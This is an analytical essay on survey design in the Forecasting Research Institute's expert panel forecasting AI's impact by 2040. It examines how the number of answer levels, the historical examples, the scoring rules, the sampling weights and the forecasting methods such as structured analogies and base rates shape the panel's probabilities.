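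Murphy and colleagues dropped a LEAP question about how much classroom time American pupils would spend with AI tutors because of "substantial misinterpretation." They also found an error in the background information for a question on jobs. The table of blue-collar employment implied growth of about 11% in a year, while the line beneath it gave the correct figure of 2.67%. A panelist who relied on the table would have greatly overestimated normal growth.

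Both problems were found because the questions were about things people can count. A misreading of the impact question would be harder to notice, since any six percentages that add up to 100 look sensible.

### How many levels to offer

The wording of a question can change the probability someone gives to the same event. A person asked how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week will probably think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. If she is asked which day will be the hottest and how likely it is to be Sunday, she will think of seven. If she knows nothing about the forecast and divides the probability evenly, she will give Sunday one chance in two under the first wording and one in seven under the second.

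Psychologists call the resulting error partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people typically start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore end up too close to an even spread.

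Fox and Clemen reported five studies. In the first two, they found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities, which a researcher must divide into ranges. The third and fourth showed that the effect shrinks as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis were also susceptible, although their work includes getting probability estimates from other people.

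Fox and Clemen also considered older explanations that psychologists had developed for a similar error with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When some branches are missing from a fault tree, people tend to give too little probability to "all other causes." This may be because listed causes are easier to think of, because people are unsure what a category includes, or because they take the list as a hint about what the researcher considers important. Fox and Clemen concluded that these explanations could not fully account for their results.

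A simple model turns the idea into arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of options and *w* the weight that a person leaves on the even spread. Her answer for any one level is then:

answer = w/n + (1 − w) × considered belief

Suppose *w* is 0.3 and a panelist believes, on reflection, that AI has a 30% chance of reaching Level 9 or 10. With six levels, the even spread contributes 0.3 × 2/6, or 10 points, and her own belief contributes 0.7 × 30%, or 21 points, so she answers 31%. If the designer merges Levels 5, 6 and 7 into one option, Levels 9 and 10 become two of four options. The even spread then contributes 0.3 × 2/4, or 15 points, and she answers 36%.

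| Options on the form | Options covering Levels 9 and 10 | Her answer for Levels 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 of 6 | 31% |
| 7 or below, 8, 9, 10 | 2 of 4 | 36% |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or above | 1 of 5 | 27% |
| Below 9, 9 or above | 1 of 2 | 36% |

The last row is a yes-or-no question that could be based on Karnofsky's threshold. Under this model, an expert could give 31% on LEAP's form and 36% on a form about transformative AI without changing her mind. Splitting Levels 9 and 10 into good and bad outcomes would help a government that wants to prepare for disasters, but it would also raise her forecast to 36%, because four of the eight options would then cover those levels.

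The value of 0.3 is illustrative, since no one has measured *w* for experts answering the impact question. If *w* were 0.1, merging the three lower levels would move her answer by less than 2 points. Experts on AI may rely less on an even spread than Fox and Clemen's less knowledgeable participants did. But much of what LEAP's experts know concerns models and markets, and the impact question also requires a view on how electricity and farming affected society.

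Experts did not simply divide their probability equally among LEAP's six levels, although a weaker pull in that direction could still have affected their answers. In 2025 they put an average of 32% on the top two levels, close to the 33% that an even spread would give. But the experts who took part in both years had an average level of 7.86 in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, compared with 7.5 for an even spread. With about a third of their probability on the top two levels, they must have leaned toward the upper end of Levels 5 to 8 to reach that average. The difference from an even spread was clearer in 2026, when experts gave 35% to Level 8, about twice its even share of 17%, and a combined 30% to Levels 5 to 7, which would have received 50% under an even spread.

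Each panelist's answers limit how strong that pull can be. The formula gives every level at least *w/n*, so a panelist who assigns only 1% to Level 5 can't have a *w* above 0.06. Researchers could calculate this upper limit for everyone on the panel. It would not detect the pull in a panelist who first ruled out windshield wipers and VCRs as absurd and then leaned toward an even spread over the four remaining levels. Her answer for the top two levels would be too high.

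Partition dependence also makes changes in belief look smaller than they are. The experts' average level rose by 0.20 from 2025 to 2026. If *w* was 0.3 in both years, only 70% of a change in belief shows up in the answers, so their considered beliefs would have risen by 0.20/0.7, or about 0.29. The number of levels can't explain the rise, because the Institute asked the same question both times.

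There may be no correct number of levels to offer. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that people and standard probability theory both need a complete list of possibilities, but such lists are often disputed or incomplete. LEAP's separate question about AI progress by 2030 has this problem. Panelists divide their forecast among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and even in the slow scenario AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In 2025, panelists who expected AI to stall also had to choose "slow". The average expert gave that scenario 28%, and the answers don't show how much of this was for a world in which AI barely improved.

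### Electricity and automobiles on the same level

The impact question explains each level with a name, a description and historical examples. Level 8 is named "technology of the century," described as "broadly disruptive in society," and illustrated by electricity and automobiles. The description sets a lower standard than the examples. A panelist who thinks AI has already upset schools, hiring and the arts could call it broadly disruptive today, but if she compares it with electricity, she will probably say it hasn't done as much.

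The two examples for Level 8 also differ in importance, and electricity easily beat the automobile in Zvi's polls. Someone who expects AI to matter slightly less than the car must round up to Level 8 or down to Level 7, where the example is social media. People who take electricity as the standard will round down more often. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give Level 8 probabilities that are many percentage points apart.

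Level 9 is harder to interpret because its examples are different kinds of things. The wheel is a single invention, agriculture is a way of life, and the Industrial Revolution was a period that produced many inventions. A panelist who compares AI with the wheel may count only what AI systems do themselves. One who compares it with the Industrial Revolution may also count the drugs, robots and new materials that people develop with AI's help, and the laws and habits that change in response.

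LEAP's wording doesn't settle how much credit a technology gets for what follows from it. A panelist who believes that AI will be to this century what steam was to the nineteenth could therefore choose either Level 8 or Level 9. Steam may belong on Level 8 with electricity, because it was one part of the Industrial Revolution. But the Industrial Revolution might have been much smaller without steam, so Level 9 is more appropriate if steam gets credit for everything it made possible.

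Examples also affect how readers interpret the results. The Institute's 2025 summary illustrates Level 9 partly with the printing press, which was not among the question's examples, while its 2026 summary uses agriculture. Many readers would consider printing a smaller change than agriculture, so "at least as important as the printing press" will sound more modest than "at least as important as agriculture," even though both phrases describe the probability that panelists gave to Levels 9 and 10.

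A designer could reduce the ambiguity by using one example per level, choosing single technologies throughout, and adding a sentence about indirect effects. But if electricity were the only example for Level 8, each panelist's understanding of that level would depend entirely on what they think electricity did. A second example gives panelists who know little about electricity's history something else to go by.

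### Which years of electricity?

Panelists forecast AI's impact at the end of 2040, but the question sets no date for judging the historical technologies they compare it with. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it will be 18 years old by the end of 2040. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, and 18 years later, in 1900, few American homes had electric light. If electricity itself were judged at that age, it might have been at Level 7 or lower.

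A panelist who believes that AI will follow exactly the same course as electricity could give two different answers, depending on how she interprets the question. If she compares AI in 2040 with everything electricity has done up to now, she should expect AI to fall short of Level 8. She should choose Level 8 if she compares the two at the same age, since she assumes they match, or if she asks what people in 2040 will think AI is on its way to becoming. Panelists who answered differently for this reason could not settle their disagreement by arguing about whether AI resembles electricity.

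Choosing a starting date for AI adds to the difficulty. The field got its name in the mid-1950s. If AI is counted from 1956, it will be 84 years old in 2040. Electric power reached that age in 1966, when nearly every American home had it. With that starting date, comparing the two at the same age gives almost the same result as using electricity's full effect.

Comparing technologies at equal ages doesn't make sense at the higher levels. Eighteen years after people first planted wheat, farming had changed very little outside a few villages, so a technology could match that record with hardly any noticeable effect. The phrase "by the end of 2040" best fits a comparison of what AI has done by then with what the older technologies have done in total. Most panelists may well have read it that way. If so, Levels 9 and 10 set a very high standard, since AI would have to match, in less than two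 decades, changes that took thousands of years.

The printed question also has smaller ambiguities. One sentence refers to AI's level "at the end of 2040" and another to its level "by the end of 2040." These can differ if AI's impact falls, for example because governments ban most uses of it in 2038. The instructions also tell panelists to choose the scenario closest to their true beliefs, which sounds like a request for one answer, but panelists then have to give six probabilities.

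A clearer version might read: "Compare the effects that AI has had by December 31, 2040, with all the effects that electricity has had up to today." A designer more interested in AI's long-run importance could instead compare a set period, such as the first 50 years of each technology, but would need a much later date than 2040.

### Giving each half of the panel different examples

Researchers can measure the effect of the examples with a split-sample test. They divide the panel at random, give each group a version of the question with different examples, and compare the average forecasts. Random assignment should make the groups similar in their beliefs about AI, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the examples.

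For the impact question, researchers could show half the panel LEAP's current examples. The other half would see the same level names and descriptions, but with only automobiles on Level 8 and only the printing press on Level 9. The number of levels, the deadline and the background text would have to stay the same to avoid the problem with the list of rare events, where several things changed at once. If the second half gave much more probability to Level 9 or above, that would suggest the printing press sets a lower standard than agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. A separate test could vary the number of levels while keeping the examples fixed.

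The size of the panel limits what such a test can detect. If individual experts' answers for Levels 9 and 10 have a standard deviation of 25 points, dividing LEAP's 339 experts into two equal groups gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference between the groups' averages. That is as large as the effect of going from six levels to four in the worked example. Testing four versions would raise the margin for each comparison to more than 7 points. A test on LEAP's public sample of about 1,400 could detect a gap of 3 points, but the extinction survey is a reason to doubt that experts respond to wording as the public does.

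Because the same people return to LEAP, the Institute could learn more from a small panel by comparing each expert's new answer with their previous one. Between 2025 and 2026, 74% of participants changed their answers by no more than one level on average, so much of the variation between people would cancel out. Some experts might remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make the wording appear to matter less than it does.

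No one appears to have published a test of this kind for the Technological Richter Scale question. One of LEAP's researchers has written that the panel includes framing tests and that the results will follow, without saying whether those tests involve the historical examples. LEAP could run one without interrupting the series that began in 2025, since half of the panel could keep answering the original question.

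## Choosing forecasters and collecting their probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it built invitation lists for four fields. The computer science list included highly cited AI researchers from several age groups and people who had written top-rated papers at the main machine-learning conferences. The economics list included leading authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and attendees of conferences on the economics of AI. The industry list included contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Waymo. For policy, the Institute identified 62 think tanks, or AI programs within them, and at first chose up to five researchers at random from each.

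Murphy and colleagues also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, so that invitees would not refer only like-minded colleagues. The referrals added 172 invitees.

| Field | People on the lists | Completed a survey | Share | Panelists by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
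| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column has a higher total, presumably because it includes people who joined through referrals. A professor who has moved to an AI company is also counted as industry in that column.

The Institute recruited superforecasters much more easily, and 60 of the 67 it invited took part. For the public sample of about 1,400, it wrote to some 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree. The sample is weighted to match the US population but still consists largely of unusually persistent survey-takers.

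### Pay and effort

An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. That comes to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. The true hourly rates are somewhat lower, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to look something up.

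Paying all 339 experts to complete every survey would cost $678,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,071,000 would cover about 19 months of these payments, so doubling the panel to detect smaller effects of wording would be expensive.

Each survey has five or six questions, so the median expert spent seven to nine minutes on each question, including reading the background and writing a rationale. That is a short time for someone who has never compared AI with agriculture to settle on six probabilities. Superforecasters also wrote more, with about 47% of their rationales running past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

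The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by only 4% before the third. The loss is greater for repeated questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, which included the impact question, and the eighth, which repeated it. Changes over time therefore describe the panelists who stayed, and they may be more interested in AI than those who left.

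### Who accepted the invitation

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a serious danger. People with ties to the movement made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The Institute defined these ties broadly, counting people whose employer had received money from the movement and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risk. They may have responded more often because they were more likely to know and trust the Institute. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

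Murphy and colleagues corrected for these gaps with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They counted each respondent with ties to Effective Altruism as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.19 people (86/72), which lowered the share with such ties from 28% to 14%. They then adjusted for laboratory employment, age, experience, gender, continent, education and field. Each adjustment slightly changed the shares set by earlier ones, so they repeated the cycle until all the shares were close to their targets. In the first wave, raking brought the Effective Altruism share to 12% and the laboratory share to 16%. The researchers also gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight, although policy specialists made up 35% of the panel.

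Weighting barely changed the headline results, partly because it only reduced the share of panelists with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 14%. Suppose these panelists give an average of 45% to Levels 9 and 10 of the Technological Richter Scale, and everyone else gives 27%. The unweighted average is 32.0% (0.28 × 45 + 0.72 × 27) and the weighted average is 29.5% (0.14 × 45 + 0.86 × 27), so an 18-point difference between the two groups moves the overall result by only 2.5 points.

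The four fields also gave similar forecasts, so changing their weights could not change the overall forecasts much. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, reports statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between fields, or 7.8%, compared with the 5% expected by chance alone.

Weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers measured. Doubling the weight of the laboratory employees who answered doesn't add the opinions of those who didn't. If the employees who expect the most dramatic changes were too busy to join, the extra weight would go to their more skeptical colleagues. Some panelists also skip questions because they have inside information, so the panel loses some of its best-informed members on those questions. The stable results are good evidence that the panel's surplus of people with ties to Effective Altruism did not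 produce the high forecasts. They are weaker evidence that the forecasts were unaffected by how few laboratory employees replied.

### Probabilities, ranges and dates

On the impact question, panelists give a probability for each category. When the outcome is a quantity, they usually give three quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each panelist gave the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The experts' median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%.

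Three quantiles are quick to give and work well for a quantity whose possible values run smoothly from low to high, but they leave out the extremes. A panelist whose 75th percentile is 28% thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a higher share, but her answer doesn't show whether she has 30% or 90% in mind.

On the impact question, three quantiles could hide a large chance of an extreme outcome. The economist in the earlier example gives 35% to Level 7 or below and 75% to Level 8 or below, so her quantiles would be 7, 8 and 8. They would not show that she gives a 25% chance to an impact like that of agriculture or the rise of humans. Asking for a probability at every level takes longer and, as Fox and Clemen's experiments suggest, pulls answers toward an even spread. It is still the better format for readers who are mainly worried about extreme outcomes.

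Researchers who want to know when something will happen can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a year. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of these formats. Some gave the chance that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. Others gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach a fixed level, such as 10% or 50%. Answers for fixed years tended to imply later dates.

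The two formats should give the same result, since both describe a single curve of probability rising over time. The results may differ because people treat the numbers on the form as a hint. Someone who sees "10 years" may think of it as a short time and give a low probability, while someone who sees "50%" may name the first year the milestone seems plausible. Unlike the gap between "tasks" and "occupations," this effect can't come from a difference in meaning, because the milestone is the same in both formats.

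For its impact question, LEAP gave experts a year, 2040, and asked for a probability. For its AGI question, it gave them a probability and asked for the year, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. This difference probably doesn't explain why experts thought AGI by 2039 was less likely than an impact on the scale of agriculture's by 2040. If the AI Impacts result holds for these questions, fixing the year should have lowered the probability experts gave for the impact.

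The median date is also easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is around 2057. This calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all, but 2050 is too early on any calculation that includes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive.

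### Rewarding an honest number

When researchers can check an outcome, they can pay forecasters for accuracy, but a badly chosen payment rule encourages people to misreport what they think. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports her real probability. For questions about whether an event will happen, LEAP uses the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

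Suppose a panelist believes there is a 30% chance that AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by a certain date. If *p* is the probability she believes and *r* the one she reports, her expected penalty is:

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is 0.21 whatever she reports. The other term is zero only if she reports exactly 30%.

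| Reported probability | Expected penalty if she believes 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed an event had a 30% chance would do better to claim that it was impossible. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, reporting 30% would give her an average penalty of 0.42 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), while reporting 0% would give her an average of only 0.30.

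For quantiles, LEAP uses a rule that, at the 25% point, penalizes guessing too high three times as much per unit as guessing too low, and does the reverse at the 75% point. Suppose a panelist answers 9%, 18% and 28% for work hours. If the true share is 12%, her penalties are 0.25 × 3, 0.5 × 6 and 0.25 × 16, a total of 7.75. If it is 40%, they are 0.25 × 31, 0.5 × 22 and 0.75 × 12, a total of 27.75. A wider range would have raised the first total and reduced the second, so she does best with a range that matches her actual uncertainty.

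Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can undo the incentive to report honestly. If several hundred people compete and only the best score wins, a panelist who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening has a reason to report 0%. She would expect that answer to earn a perfect score on the question seven times out of ten, which reporting 30% can never do.

None of this works for the impact question, because nobody will ever decide which level AI reached. The Institute instead offered ten $200 prizes for the rationales its team considered most thoughtful and informative. It used both people and language models to judge the rationales, and kept the criteria secret so that panelists could not tailor their answers to them.

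The prizes give panelists a reason to explain their forecasts, but not to report accurate probabilities. The explanations are useful because they show how people interpret the levels. However, an expert who gives 5% to Level 10 and one who gives 25% have the same chance of winning if they argue equally well. A panelist might even do better by defending an unusual position than by reporting a dull one she believes. For another question in the same survey, about AI's weaknesses, the Institute told panelists they were likely to win by naming an important weakness that few others mentioned but many would accept on reflection.

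The money probably had little effect either way. If the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters had equal chances of winning and nobody from the public won, each could expect about $5 from the prizes, compared with $83 or $167 for completing the survey. Most panelists probably reported what they believed, since they had no financial reason not to. But someone who wanted governments to take AI more seriously could raise her probability for Level 10 without losing money, and the Institute would be unable to detect it.

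### Asking what the panel will say

Researchers can use an intersubjective question to score a judgment that no outside measurement can settle. They ask panelists to predict what a panel will say later, then check the prediction against the panel's answers. LEAP used this approach in 2025 for a question about how far AI capabilities would advance by the end of 2030.

Panelists read descriptions of three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can book a family vacation and write a decent short story. In the moderate one, it can handle most five-day freelance programming jobs and run projects lasting several days. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people, writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into months or less. The Institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in December 2030.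 On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. But a share of votes and a probability are different things, as the following example shows. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 75% of the panel to choose "rapid." If it isn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because some panelists are easily impressed. The share she expects on average is:

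0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 15% = 21%

Ben thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress but expects the panel to be harder to convince, with 56% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.30 × 56% + 0.70 × 6%, which is also 21%. Ana and Ben give the same answer although Ben considers rapid progress three times as likely as Ana does. Nobody could work out either probability from the 21% without knowing how Ana and Ben expect the other panelists to answer.

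The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) illustrated this objection with an election. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't give his chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%. The post's other example was a hypothetical question about what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should apparently answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

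The volcano example is weaker than it looks because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 51% chance that every expert says yes and a 49% chance that none does, that average is 51%, the same as the probability of an eruption. The two match because the experts will be unanimous and right. Panelists judging AI progress are likely to disagree even when they have seen the same events, so the election is the better comparison.

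Panelists also probably did not work through any of this. The request for a share of panelists comes before the scenarios, which fill about three pages, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. The 23% probably mixes predicted vote shares with direct probabilities, in proportions that nobody can now determine. Anyone who tried to predict the vote also needed to know who would be voting. The Institute told panelists that 40% of the experts were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but in the final count those shares were 22% and 20%.

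By early December 2025, the Institute had reworded the result in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert believes 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question.

The same critic had first objected that the report had no stagnation scenario. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking officially for the Institute, replied that panelists had been asked which scenario was "best matching". A stagnant world would therefore be closest to the slow scenario, and a world that went beyond the rapid scenario would be closest to the rapid one. He accepted that the report should have included this qualification and said he would add it. He also defended the short list, saying that more scenarios would have taken longer to read, and noted that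 some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

His reply shows that every possible future fits one of the three options, but it doesn't address the critic's other concern, that a panelist who reads an ambitious description labeled "slow" may start to regard that much progress as the minimum. The author agreed that framing matters and pointed to the Technological Richter Scale as a question that covers a fuller range. Measuring how much the labels affected the answers would require giving a random half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario.

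In 2026 the Institute avoided the confusion over vote shares by asking for the probability that more than half of panelists will agree that AGI exists. If it had worded the scenario question this way, Ana would have answered 10% and Ben 30%, because each expects a majority for "rapid" only if progress really is rapid. Their answers could still differ from their beliefs about AI if they expected the majority to be wrong, but the researchers would have collected probabilities.

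The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked panelists to assume one of the scenarios when forecasting. In the ninth wave, it asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100, first supposing slow progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. The median expert answered 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports a similar exercise in the tenth wave on the benefits of rapid progress, with forecasts that include a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Panelists don't have to predict a vote to answer such questions, but their answers are comparable only if they imagine the same scenario.

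The Institute could even use an intersubjective rule to pay panelists on the impact question, for example by rewarding accurate predictions of the average probability that superforecasters will give to Level 9. This would reward careful thought if working out the right answer is the best way to predict other people's answers. But it would also reward a panelist for hiding a well-founded opinion that she knows the others don't share. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the Institute was running experiments to find out which intersubjective rules produce accurate answers and are simple enough for forecasters to understand.

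### Forecasting after discussion

LEAP's panelists answer alone, but other researchers let forecasters learn from one another before giving their final answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a coordinator collects anonymous forecasts, sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and then asks again, often several times. Anonymity is meant to stop a famous professor from swaying the group by reputation alone.

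Answers in Delphi studies usually move closer together, but that doesn't show that they have become more accurate. Suppose five experts give 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 80% to Level 9 or above. After seeing a summary of the group's answers and reasons, the expert who gave 80% drops to 40% and the one who gave 5% rises to 12%. They may have learned something from the others' reasons, or they may have disliked standing out. A coordinator could separate these explanations by sending half the group only the numbers and the other half the numbers and the reasons.

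LEAP has a weak form of this feedback, because the Institute publishes the results and later repeats some of the questions. Among people who answered both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the difference between experts' and superforecasters' average levels on the impact question fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters may have moved toward the experts' published answers, or both groups may have reacted to the same nine months of news about AI.

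The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 involved much more argument. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of either experts or superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and read the reasoning of another team. The Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. After about four months, few participants had changed their minds much. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave about 3%.

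About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who remained were unusually keen to debate. This should have made persuasion easier if they were also more open-minded than those who left, or harder if they had stayed to defend a position.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers recruit people who disagree and have them look for the source of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one with 22 forecasters and experts who held opposing views on AI's danger to humanity. At the end, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially toward the other.

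These projects dealt with extinction and similar catastrophes, on which many participants already had firm opinions. Discussion might narrow disagreement more on the impact question, because some of that disagreement comes from reading the scale differently. If one panelist places today's AI at Level 5 and another places it at Level 8, they could discover the difference within minutes, and one of them might revise her forecast for 2040 without changing any belief about AI. Researchers would need to collect probabilities privately before and after the discussion to distinguish such clarifications from real changes of mind.

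## Deriving a probability from past technologies

An expert who compares AI to the printing press still has to turn the comparison into a probability. She can look at what happened in the most similar cases, count how often technologies with a similar impact have appeared, work out how long ambitious research efforts usually take, or estimate how much earlier technologies added to economic growth. With each approach, her choice of cases can affect the probability more than her beliefs about AI do.

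### Rating the most similar cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team designing a course for Israeli high schools. He asked the members how long they would need to prepare a proposal, and they predicted between 18 and 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work to recall similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the earlier projects but had not used them in his own prediction.

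Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this story and propose a method that makes experts use what they know:

1. An organizer writes a short description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes.
2. The organizer recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as she can think of.
4. She lists similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches what happened in that case.
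5. The organizer derives a forecast from her answers by a rule fixed in advance.

In their experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar. One expert, for example, had to predict how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end. He rated a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The outcome of the bank takeover matched the option in which the bidder succeeds at about the original price, so that option became the forecast.

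Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already occurred and offered three to six possible outcomes for each.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
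| Structured analogies, experts with two or more cases | 56% |
| The same, with direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the published version, reports the same overall results. The method did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, but eight is a small sample, and the 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. The researchers also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. In the telephone takeover, only 8% of the structured forecasts were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

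In 22 forecasts, experts predicted something that their own analogies did not support. Only 25% of those predictions were correct, while the rule was right 45% of the time when applied to the same experts' analogies. A panelist who lists several past technologies and then chooses a percentage by feel may be losing information in the same way.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reported a smaller benefit in a later test. For events such as conflicts and epidemics, structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgment.

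These results may not carry over to technologies. A pay dispute either ends in a strike or doesn't, but people still disagree about which level credit cards reached on the Technological Richter Scale. There have also been thousands of pay disputes but few technologies as important as electricity. Experts may also have lived through a dispute like the one they are forecasting. In the experiment, forecasts based on cases from the experts' own lives, or the lives of people close to them, were correct 49% of the time, compared with 37% for cases they knew only from other accounts. No panelist remembers the arrival of farming or the first power stations. The technologies they do remember arriving, such as social media and the internet, belong to Levels 7 and 8, so a method that favors familiar cases would also favor those levels.

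The rule also picks a single outcome, while the impact question requires six probabilities. One solution is to divide 100% among the outcomes in proportion to the similarity ratings. Suppose a panelist rates the internet 8, electricity 7, the Industrial Revolution 5 and social media 4. Only the Industrial Revolution is Level 9, so Level 9 gets 5/24, or 21%. If she also remembers the printing press and agriculture, both Level 9, and rates them 6 and 3, Level 9's probability doubles to 14/33, or 42%, though she has learned nothing about AI.

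Green and Armstrong tried a similar way of dividing forecasts among the outcomes, and it was 40% accurate, compared with 46% for forecasts based on the single most similar case. A list of technologies recalled from memory also does not show how often large changes occur, because people remember the inventions that changed the world far more easily than those that didn't.

### One technology in a thousand years

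To estimate how often, a forecaster can start from Silver's labels. If a Level 9 technology appears about once in 1,000 years, and such arrivals are independent and equally likely in every year, the chance of at least one during a given period is:

chance = 1 − exp(−length of period / average gap between arrivals)

At a rate of one every thousand years, the chance of a new Level 9 technology in the 15 years from the end of 2025 to the end of 2040 is 1 − exp(−15/1000), or 1.5%. For a Level 8 technology, at one a century, it is 1 − exp(−15/100), or 14%. Both figures cover any technology, so the chance that it will be AI in particular must be lower, unless the forecaster has other evidence about AI.

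LEAP's experts gave Levels 9 and 10 an average probability of 32% in 2025, compared with a base rate of 1.5%. In odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, the experts' figure is about 1 to 2 and the base rate is about 1 to 66. The experts' odds are therefore about 31 times the base rate's. Including Level 10, at one arrival in 10,000 years, raises the base rate only to 1.6%.

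By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by 31 requires evidence that is 31 times as likely to appear if AI will reach Level 9 by 2040 as if it won't. Part of that evidence may be that a strong candidate already exists. The 1.5% applies to a 15-year period about which the forecaster knows nothing, but in 2025 she knew that hundreds of millions of people were using AI and that it was improving quickly. If a technology this promising is always visible just before a Level 9 change but in only a tenth of other periods, seeing one multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability from 1.5% to 13%. To reach the full factor of 31, she then needs further evidence that is about three times as likely if AI will reach Level 9 as if it won't.

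The result depends mostly on the assumption that one-tenth of 15-year periods have contained a technology that seemed likely to transform the economy, and nobody has measured that share. In the 1950s, serious people expected nuclear power to do so, and later generations had similar hopes for other inventions. If the share is one-half, seeing such a candidate only doubles the probability of a transformation, to about 3%.

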